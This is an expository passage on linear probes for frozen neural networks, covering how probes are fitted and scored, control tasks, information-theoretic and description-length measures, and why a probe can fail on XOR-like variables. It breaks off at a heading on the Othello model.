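# Linear probes on frozen neural networks: what their success does and does not show

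## What is a linear probe, and what does its score measure?

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that a researcher trains to predict a variable from the internal activity of a neural network, while the network stays fixed. The variable might be a word's part of speech, the breed of a dog in a photograph or the speed of a ball in a video. If the probe predicts the variable well on examples it was not trained on, the variable is linearly decodable from that part of the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. Probes take little computation and the arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to determine what a good score shows.

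### Layers, activations and frozen weights

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of adjustable numbers (the weights) and usually applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's output comes close to the right answer.

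A layer's activation, written h, is the list of numbers it computes for one input, usually a vector of several hundred to several thousand entries. Activations vary from input to input even though the weights stay the same. A layer's representation is all the activations it computes for a set of inputs, together with their geometry (which ones lie close together and which directions they spread along).

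Most current language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) or images into patches (small squares), and computes a separate activation vector for each one at every layer, so there are many vectors a probe could use. For example, the speech-capable model in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) has 49 successive representations, each with 3,840 numbers per token.

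A network is frozen when its weights stay fixed during the study. Researchers train only the probe's weights. If training the probe also changed the network's weights, the network would adapt to the probe's task, and the score would measure the adapted network instead of the original.

### The procedure

Suppose someone wants to find out whether the speed of a ball is decodable from a video network. The steps are these.

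1. Choose a layer, and a position or an average of positions within it.
2. Run the frozen network on a few thousand clips and save the activation h for each.
3. Label each saved activation with the target variable, here the ball's true speed, which a physics simulator supplies exactly.
4. Set some of the clips aside and fit the probe on the others.
5. Predict the speed for the clips set aside, and compare the predictions with the truth.

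Barez and colleagues write the probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Fitting the probe sets the matrix W and the vector b. For regression, where the target is a number, g leaves its input unchanged. For classification, g is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. When the target is a single number, W has one row, w, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h, plus a constant. The row w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction h lies.

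A regression probe minimises the squared error between its prediction and the true value. A classification probe minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class, and this method is called logistic regression. Both problems are convex, meaning that any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, so differences between two scores do not come from one fit stopping at a worse minimum than the other.

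When an activation has more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can in general reproduce any training labels exactly, even random ones. Researchers guard against this with held-out data and with a regularisation penalty, usually λ times the sum of the squared weights, which they add to the error. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Least squares with this penalty is called ridge regression. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process video and text together, uses penalised logistic regression for labels and ridge regression for counts, which is typical of current practice.

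Three scores are common. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. It flatters a probe on lopsided data, since a constant guess scores 90% when nine examples in ten share a label. R² is the usual score for numerical targets:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Correlation measures only how closely the predictions and true values follow a straight-line relationship. If the true speeds are 2, 4 and 6 metres per second and the predictions are 12, 14 and 16, the correlation is 1 but R² is −36.5. A paper that reports only correlation therefore does not show whether the probe's predictions had the right scale or offset.

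### A regression by hand

Let the activation be a single number h, and take four training clips with known speeds y in metres per second.

| h | y | prediction | error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.1 | −0.1 |

The mean of h is 2.5 and the mean of y is 4. Multiplying each clip's deviations from these two means gives 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 3, which add up to 7. The squared deviations of h are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5. The slope w is the first sum divided by the second, 7/5 = 1.4, and the intercept b is 4 − 1.4 × 2.5 = 0.5. These values give the predictions in the table. The squared errors add up to 0.2 and the squared deviations of y add up to 10, so R² on the training clips is 1 − 0.2/10 = 0.98.

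A fifth clip, not used to fit the probe, has h = 6 and a true speed of 7. The probe predicts 1.4 × 6 + 0.5 = 8.9, an error of 1.9. A single point has no spread around its own mean, so we compare the probe with predicting the training mean of 4, which would be off by 3. Held-out R² is 1 − 1.9²/3² = 1 − 3.61/9, or about 0.60.

With a ridge penalty of λ = 2 on the slope, the divisor grows from 5 to 7, the slope becomes 1 and b becomes 1.5. R² on the training clips drops to 0.90 because the line fits those four points less closely. On the fifth clip, the prediction is 7.5 and R² rises to 0.97. The numbers in this example are convenient ones, and a penalty can also be too strong. At λ = 30, the slope is 0.2 and the held-out R² falls to 0.41. Researchers therefore choose λ by trying several values on data separate from the final test.

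### Choices that move the score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov points out that a probe's performance depends on the probe, the data used for probing, the network, and the data that trained the network. Only the network and its training data concern the object of study. Several practical decisions about the probe and the probing data can shift a score by more than the effect a researcher hopes to find.

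Which layer scores best depends on the target variable. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) probed for token identity and found it most decodable in the earliest layers and least decodable around the middle of the network. Many abstract variables show the reverse pattern. Most studies therefore fit a probe at every layer, but the best of 49 noisy test scores will be too high by luck alone. *Have I Seen Enough?* avoids this bias by choosing both the layer and the penalty in an inner loop, on held-out groups that are separate from the test groups. It also rescales the activations using statistics from the training portion only.

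A probe's score also depends on which vector within the layer it uses. In a language model, only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, because each activation depends only on its own token and those before it. In a vision transformer, the probe can use the activation of one patch, the average over all patches, or a global token, an extra position that collects information from the whole image. *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization* (2026) compared the average with the global token on ImageNet classification for several image models trained without labels. Switching from the average to the global token, with the network unchanged, raised the probe's accuracy from 70.31% to 76.46% for DINO and from 71.44% to 76.40% for iBOT. For MAE, which is trained to reconstruct hidden patches, the average was slightly better, at 66.32% against 65.61%.

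Average pooling can also remove the physical information researchers want to measure, such as an object's position. If the activations encoded a ball's position only through which patch responded, their average would be the same wherever the ball was. *Attention, Please!* (2025) benchmarks attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each patch. This often helps, but the weights then depend on the activations, so the probe as a whole is no longer linear.

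Researchers make the worst mistakes when they split the data. Two overlapping windows from one video contain nearly the same frames and the same speed. If one window is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe with thousands of weights can do well on the second because it fitted the first, and the score will not carry over to new videos. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends grouping each source record with everything derived from it before splitting. The study of the audio model follows that rule by keeping all of a speaker's recordings on one side of the split, except where the speaker's identity is the target.

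Leakage of this kind usually inflates a score, but it can also lower one. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical text examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example in the training set and its partner in the test set, where the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split gave 0.56 at that layer and about 0.88 at the best layer. Choosing a layer by the leaky score would have been no better than choosing at random, and possibly worse.

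A probe's score can stay high after a leak between its training and test data is fixed. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained pairs of language models on different random data and fitted a probe to tell which model in a pair had produced an activation. In the first analysis, near-identical activations appeared on both sides of the train/test split. After Zolfaghari grouped them so that they stayed on the same side, the probe still had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, so the leak did not explain the high score. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.)

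### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

Belinkov traces the method to Köhn (2015) and Gupta et al. (2015), who trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words, to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The term "probe" and the layer-by-layer design came later, mainly from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate softmax(Wh + b) to every layer of an image classifier to predict the classifier's own classes, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

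Alain and Bengio wanted to explain why linear classifiers did better on deeper layers, even though deeper layers cannot contain more information about an image's class. Each layer is computed from the one before, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it can at best preserve that information. They concluded that a probe measures how much of the information is in a form that a linear classifier can use, not how much is present. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person in danger could recognize the lion in time only from the photograph. Similarly, the pixels of a video completely determine the ball's speed, but a linear probe on those pixels may fail to predict it.

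Alain and Bengio tested probes on three networks. The smallest was a convolutional network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Before training, when the network's weights were random, the probes' test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network, with most of the drop at the first nonlinear step. After training, error fell at almost every layer. In ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, probe error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and final block. Inception v3 showed the same gradual improvement. Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, even though training directly rewards it only at the last layer.

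Probe error on ResNet-50 falls with depth partly because the deeper probes had more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, so each probe received one number per channel. That gave 256 inputs in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. The number of inputs does not explain the whole drop, because error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels each.

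They also used probes to find a fault in a deliberately absurd 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, although the network as a whole was training successfully.

The claim about depth has not held up as a general rule. It concerned classifiers probed for the same classes they were learning to output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that, in language models, probes for sentiment, truthfulness or political perspective typically do best in the middle layers and often do worse towards the end. They consider it an open problem why the middle layers are best.

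### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes owe much of their popularity to an idea about how networks store things. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. An activation is then approximately a sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the fixed direction for one concept and each α is the strength of that concept in the present input. An early piece of evidence came from word vectors in 2013: the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with making the phrase popular. They counted 2 new papers using it in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

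If the hypothesis is true of some variable, a linear probe is the right tool for measuring it, because a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to measure position along a direction. A linear probe can also do very little computation of its own, so its success seems to reflect the network more than the probe. And researchers can try to change what the network does by adding a direction that the probe finds to the activations.

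The strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are linear directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are linear directions, has plenty of support, but they object that it is close to unfalsifiable, since any counterexample can count as one of the concepts that aren't linear. They propose stating each claim for a particular model, a place in it, a target variable and a distribution of inputs. The word analogies show why the distribution of inputs matters. One set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

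Many papers cite the hypothesis as their reason for using a linear probe, then cite the probe's success as evidence of linear structure. Lee and colleagues warn that a justification taken from one layer or concept may not apply to another. Researchers also have not agreed on why linear readouts succeed as often as they do. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) looks for an explanation in the constraints of the architecture.

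### Four claims behind one number

Belinkov found that authors had interpreted high probe scores as showing the "quality" of a representation, the "readability" of its information, or how the network performs its task, often without defining the terms. These interpretations involve four separate claims, each of which needs different evidence.

1. The variable is linearly decodable from this layer. A held-out score speaks to this directly, for data like the test data, once control tasks with arbitrary labels have shown that the probe is not doing the work by itself.

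2. Training put the variable there. The information may have been just as easy to read in the input, or in the same network before training. *FactoryBench (2026)*, a test of how well language models understand industrial machines, found that a probe could detect the presence of a fault in a trained model, but simple statistics of the raw sensor signal did as well (0.83 accuracy), and so did an untrained copy of the network (0.84).

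3. The representation is organised around the variable. A probe needs only one usable direction, and that direction may carry a tiny share of the differences between activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a high R² is compatible both with a layer whose main directions of variation follow the variable and with a layer in which the variable is a thin slice of a large curved structure.

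4. The network uses the variable to produce its output. A layer can contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer draws on. Evidence for use comes from interventions, in which researchers change the activations and observe what happens to the output.

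## Does a high score come from the network or from the probe?

A high held-out score may mean that the network has already computed the variable and the probe only reads it off. It may also mean that the probe learned to compute the variable from other information in the layer, using thousands of labelled training examples. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates the problem using the example of a camera. Someone can train a neural network to name the objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

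How much a probe can do by itself depends on its capacity, meaning how many different labellings of the data it can fit. Linear probes have less capacity than neural networks, but they can still fit a great many labellings.

### Counting what a linear probe can fit

Give each of p activations one of two labels. There are 2^p ways to do this, and a linear classifier can fit the ones in which a flat boundary separates the two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts them. A classifier with N adjustable weights can fit

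C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

labellings, where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. A bias counts as one more weight. The points have to be in general position, which means that no N of them are linearly dependent. (With a bias, this applies to the activations with a constant 1 appended.)

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if a boundary that produces the labelling can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point leaves one fewer free weight, so there are C(p, N−1) such labellings. So C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step back to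 a single point gives the sum above.

A straight line on a sheet of paper has N = 3 parameters, one weight for each coordinate and a bias. It can separate all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot separate are those in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. With six points, it can separate 32 of the 64 labellings.

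The base version of BERT, a 2018 transformer that many probing studies use, has activations with 768 entries, so a two-class linear probe with a bias has 769 weights. It can fit every labelling of 769 points in general position, and exactly half of all labellings of 1,538 points. The share it can fit falls abruptly, from more than 99.9% at 1,400 points to about 4 in 100,000 at 1,700. Cover therefore proposed two points per weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. Real activations often lie close to a surface of fewer dimensions, in which case these shares are only upper limits.

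A perfect score on 769 training clips is therefore not evidence of anything, but testing on held-out data solves this part of the problem. Suppose 1,538 activations are labelled by coin flips and the labelling happens to be separable. A new point is ambiguous if the boundaries that fit the training data disagree about its class. The probability of this is C(p, N−1)/C(p, N), or 96% here. Since the labels of new points are also coin flips, held-out accuracy will be near 50% however well the probe fits its training set. A good held-out score therefore rules out the possibility that the probe only memorised individual training examples.

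A high score on test examples does not rule out that the probe learned a rule of its own, because training and test examples have a lot in common. In text, the same words appear in both. If the activation identifies the word, a probe can learn from its training labels that "the" is a determiner and apply this to every "the" in the test set. The score would be the same whether the network had computed the part of speech or had only passed along the word's identity.

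### Random labels that recur

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, a 2018 language model whose recurrent layers read a sentence in both directions. They trained probes on 39,832 newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it kept that tag in every training and test sentence.

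ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they are arbitrary. A probe can still do well on held-out sentences by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The most it can reach is the share of held-out words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

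A second pair of tasks uses grammatical dependencies. In the real task, the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on ("love" depends on "blind" in "greed can blind love"). In the control task, each vocabulary word follows one of three rules, chosen at random: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

The linear probe for tags was the usual softmax(Wh + b). Its counterpart for dependencies was a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's activation by a matrix and then by the other word's activation. The nonlinear probes were multilayer perceptrons with one or two hidden layers (MLP-1 and MLP-2) of 1,000 units each, unless the table gives another size. All scores are percentages on held-out sentences and come from probes on ELMo's first recurrent layer.

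| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | MLP-1, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tags | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

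(Hewitt and Liang subtracted before rounding, so the last digit can differ.)

Replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags could easily come from the probe's extra capacity. The linear probe could also fit random labels, though less well, with 71.2% accuracy on the random tags. On dependencies, MLP-1 scored slightly higher on the random task than on the real one.

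Most probes in use at the time were much larger than necessary. Cutting MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 12 points on random ones. A suitable penalty on the weights also helped, as did using less training data in the tagging task. Dropout, the most popular remedy, switches off random parts of the probe during training. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but lowered MLP-2's selectivity on tags from 4.2 to 3.4.

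Two layers of ELMo also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe gained its extra 0.6 points on the first layer because that layer is closer to the input, which makes it easier to tell which word an activation belongs to. They present this as an alternative explanation that the data don't rule out.

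### What selectivity leaves open

In that comparison the probe stayed the same, yet its accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2% to 65.2% between the layers. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, because the probe has to get the word's identity from the network's representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that queries a language model through a prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation doesn't contribute when the labels are random. If that were true, a probe should learn the control task equally well from any representation.

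Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang suggest comparing them to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their skill and their materials. On that view, subtracting the score on random tags from the score on real ones cannot show how much the network and the probe each contributed. A selectivity of 26 does not mean that 26 points came from the network and 71 from the probe. A probe that can memorise 93% of random tags may not have needed to memorise the real ones. Barez and colleagues read low selectivity cautiously, as leaving open what the probe has exploited. However, they read high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the variable, which is more than the test can support.

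A control task also needs a unit that recurs. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore used position as the recurring unit and gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes had positive selectivity against this second control. On average, the real probes beat it by 0.284 in AUC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For a video model,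 the recurring unit might be the shape of the moving object, and the control would test how well the probe learns a random speed assigned to each shape.

Control tasks check for one shortcut at a time. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, point to one that Hewitt and Liang's tasks would miss, which is that a probe may use information about neighbouring words contained in a word's activation. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the neighbouring words from the activation of one word, with a vocabulary of 8,282. From BERT's third layer, the probe predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time. Accuracy reached 51.2% for the previous word at its best layer, 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. From layer 0, before BERT combines information across words, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

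An activation contains information about much of the surrounding text, so a probe could learn to recognise a noun from "the" on its left and "barked" on its right. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found grammatical structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that none of the usual baselines can do so. Random tags cannot rule it out because knowing the neighbouring words does not make a random tag easier to predict.

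Velocity raises the same difficulty. Suppose that a layer stores an object's position in two successive frames. The object's velocity is the difference between the positions divided by the time between frames, which is a weighted sum of the two positions. A linear probe can therefore compute velocity from this layer even if the network never does.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between extracting structure and learning the task. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring mutual information, the number of bits that the activation h reveals about the variable Y:

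I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about Y in bits before anyone sees the activation h, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(Y | h) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy is never below it. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the information that h carries about Y. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view a researcher should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, and a linear probe gives a worse estimate.

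The same framework also undermines the use of probes to measure how much information a network holds. By the data processing inequality, a layer cannot contain more information about the probed property Y than the input does. If no two inputs produce the same activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the input can in principle be recovered from the activations, so the layer loses no information. BERT's activations for a sentence then contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, and the same proof applies to random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far sentences determine their grammar, which is a fact about language. Likewise, a perfect probe for speed would measure how far a video determines the speed of what it shows.

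To get a number that means something, Pimentel and colleagues compare the activation with a reduced version of it, c(h), such as a fixed vector for the word without its context. They call the difference the gain:

gain = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h))

In English, the part-of-speech tag has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Knowing the word's fixed vector leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty and knowing BERT's activation leaves 0.23, so the gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total entropy. BERT beat the fixed vectors at tagging in only five of eleven languages. It beat them at labelling dependencies in all eleven, by at most 12%. According to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz later showed, both in theory and in experiments, that gain and selectivity are almost equivalent criteria.

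In Turkish the estimated gain was −4.2%, although the true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but with a finite training set even these were too far from perfect. Real probes need the information in a form they can learn to use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and close by asking for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Their theorem shows that "how much information does this layer contain?" is the wrong question to ask of a deterministic network, but it does not show that linear probes measure nothing.

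Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show that a linear probe can underestimate the information in a layer. They studied a speech model with 24 transformer layers and estimated how much information each layer carries about which of 76 words is in a recording. With a linear probe, the estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. When they instead used all the remaining layers as the probe and trained those too, the estimate was higher throughout. The early layers already contained the information, but in a form that the linear probe could not use.

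### Information for a limited observer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the probe into the definition of information. Let V be the set of predictors that an observer may use, for example all linear ones. Each predictor f assigns a probability to the true value of Y, either with the activation in hand or without it (written ∅). Then

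H_V(Y | h) = the smallest average of −log f(Y | h) that any f in V achieves

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h)

The second quantity is the V-information. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. When V is limited to linear functions with Gaussian noise of fixed variance ½, V-information equals R² multiplied by the variance of Y, so a linear probe's R² is V-information on a different scale. In the hand-worked regression on four clips, R² is 0.98 and the speeds have a variance of 2.5, so the V-information is 0.98 × 2.5 = 2.45.

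V-information does not obey the data processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage. An encrypted message contains as much ordinary information as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But its V-information is close to zero for a reader who cannot decrypt it, and decrypting the message creates usable information. A network's layers can also create usable information, so Alain and Bengio's falling error rates are consistent with Pimentel and colleagues' theorem.

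V-information is also easier to estimate. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. *Data Checklist* (2024) cautions that when the predictors are neural networks, training may not find the best one in the set. This matters much less for linear probes, because fitting one is a convex problem. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adds the condition that the fitting and held-out examples must come from the same distribution.

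The definition of V-information specifies exactly what a linear probe's score measures, but it does not separate the network's contribution from the probe's. If each word always gets the same random tag, a layer has plenty of V-information about the tags, because a predictor in V can learn them and apply them to new sentences. A layer that stores two successive positions has full linear V-information about velocity. The researcher also chooses V. Linear predictors are a reasonable choice if later layers also start with a weighted sum, though those layers may not use the sum that the probe finds.

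### The cost of describing the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe predicts labels and how much effort it needs to do so. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K equally likely classes, sending n labels without a probe takes n log₂ K bits. A good probe lets Alice encode the labels in fewer bits, but Bob needs the probe to decode them, so the total includes the bits needed to describe the probe.

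One way to charge for the probe is to send its weights. Bits spent on weights are wasted if they are more precise than necessary, so the variational code uses a probability distribution β over the weights and compares it with a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − the average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

KL(β ‖ α) measures how far training moved the distribution over the probe's weights away from α, and it is the part of the total code length needed to describe the probe. The rest is the code length of the labels given the probe.

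The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Eight labels from two equally likely classes take 8 bits to encode without a probe, or 1 bit each. The first two are encoded this way and take 2 bits. If a probe trained on those two gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on each of the next two examples, those labels take 0.64 bits together. If a probe trained on the first four gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each of the last four examples, those labels take 0.30 bits together, and the total is 2.94 bits. If the labels are coin flips, the best a probe can do is give each new label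 a probability of 0.5, so the total stays at 8 bits even if the final probe fits all eight labels perfectly.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using MLP-2 at its default size, and the codes gave similar results. Encoding the training labels without any learning would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code in kilobits, real / random tags |
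|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. The variational code also prunes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, pruning cut the probe's hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length was also more consistent than accuracy across probe settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in 8 of 10 settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all 10.

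So description length, unlike V-information, can show that a probe needed a much longer code for one task than for another, even though its accuracy on the two was similar. A short code still does not show whether the regularity came from the network or the probe, since a probe that computes the difference between two stored positions also has a short description. The number of bits also depends on the probe's architecture, the block sizes and the amount of data, so it is only useful for comparisons that keep these the same.

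Even then, the comparison can mislead if the activations have different numbers of entries. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label dependencies from ELMo's word embeddings, which have 512 entries, and from its first recurrent layer, which has 1,024. The recurrent layer did better at every training-set size. Then they joined each word embedding to a copy of itself. This added no information, but the doubled embeddings beat the recurrent layer until the probe had about 2,000 training examples. With all the data, the recurrent layer was far ahead, at 85.7% against 72.9%. The online code gets longer when the probe makes mistakes after seeing only a few examples, so duplicating the entries could change its result too.

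### Accuracy plotted against complexity

A single restricted probe gives one point on a curve, and Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend plotting the whole curve. Belinkov reports the same proposal from a second 2020 paper by Pimentel and co-authors, who had by then moved from recommending the strongest probe to asking for probes that are both simple and accurate. If c is a limit on complexity, the curve is

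A(c) = the highest held-out accuracy of any probe whose complexity is at most c

Complexity could be the rank of the probe's weight matrix, its number of hidden units or its accuracy on random labels. Hewitt and Liang's results illustrate the last measure. For part-of-speech tags, accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.3% while accuracy on random tags rises from 64.0% to 92.8%. The curve of accuracy against complexity is almost flat, so a very limited probe can achieve nearly all of the score. For dependencies, MLP-2 is 4.9 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and a bilinear function cannot find some of what it finds.

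With the curve, researchers don't have to justify choosing a single probe, but they still have to choose a measure of complexity, and that choice can change which of two layers ranks higher. A flat curve also has more than one explanation. For example, a linear probe for velocity would reach its full score both on a layer that stores velocity itself and on a layer that stores two successive positions.

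## What does a failed linear probe show?

A linear probe can fail on a variable that the activation determines completely. In the smallest example, a layer's activation has two entries, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the variable is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one entry is 1.

| a | b | a XOR b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
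| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To classify a XOR b, a linear probe needs a score w₁a + w₂b + c that is positive for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair of scores adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which can't be both positive and negative, so no weights work. The best linear classifier gets three of the four cases right. If the cases are equally common, the best linear regression predicts 0.5 every time and has an R² of 0.

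If the activation also has the product ab as an entry, the linear probe a + b − 2ab is exact. The product takes only one nonlinear step to compute, because ab equals a + b − 1 with negative values replaced by zero. A later layer of the network or a nonlinear probe with a single hidden unit could compute it.

A linear probe can also miss a physical quantity that the layer's activations determine. Suppose a layer stores a ball's velocity along a line, with a minus sign for leftward motion, and the ball moves left and right equally often at the same speeds. Velocity and speed are then uncorrelated, so a linear probe for speed has an R² of 0, even though speed is the absolute value of velocity.

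The variable that is hard to decode depends on what the layer stores. If the layer had stored a and a XOR b, a linear probe could easily decode a XOR b but could not decode b, since b is the exclusive-or of the other two. Something close to this happened in the best-known case of a failed linear probe.

### The Othello model

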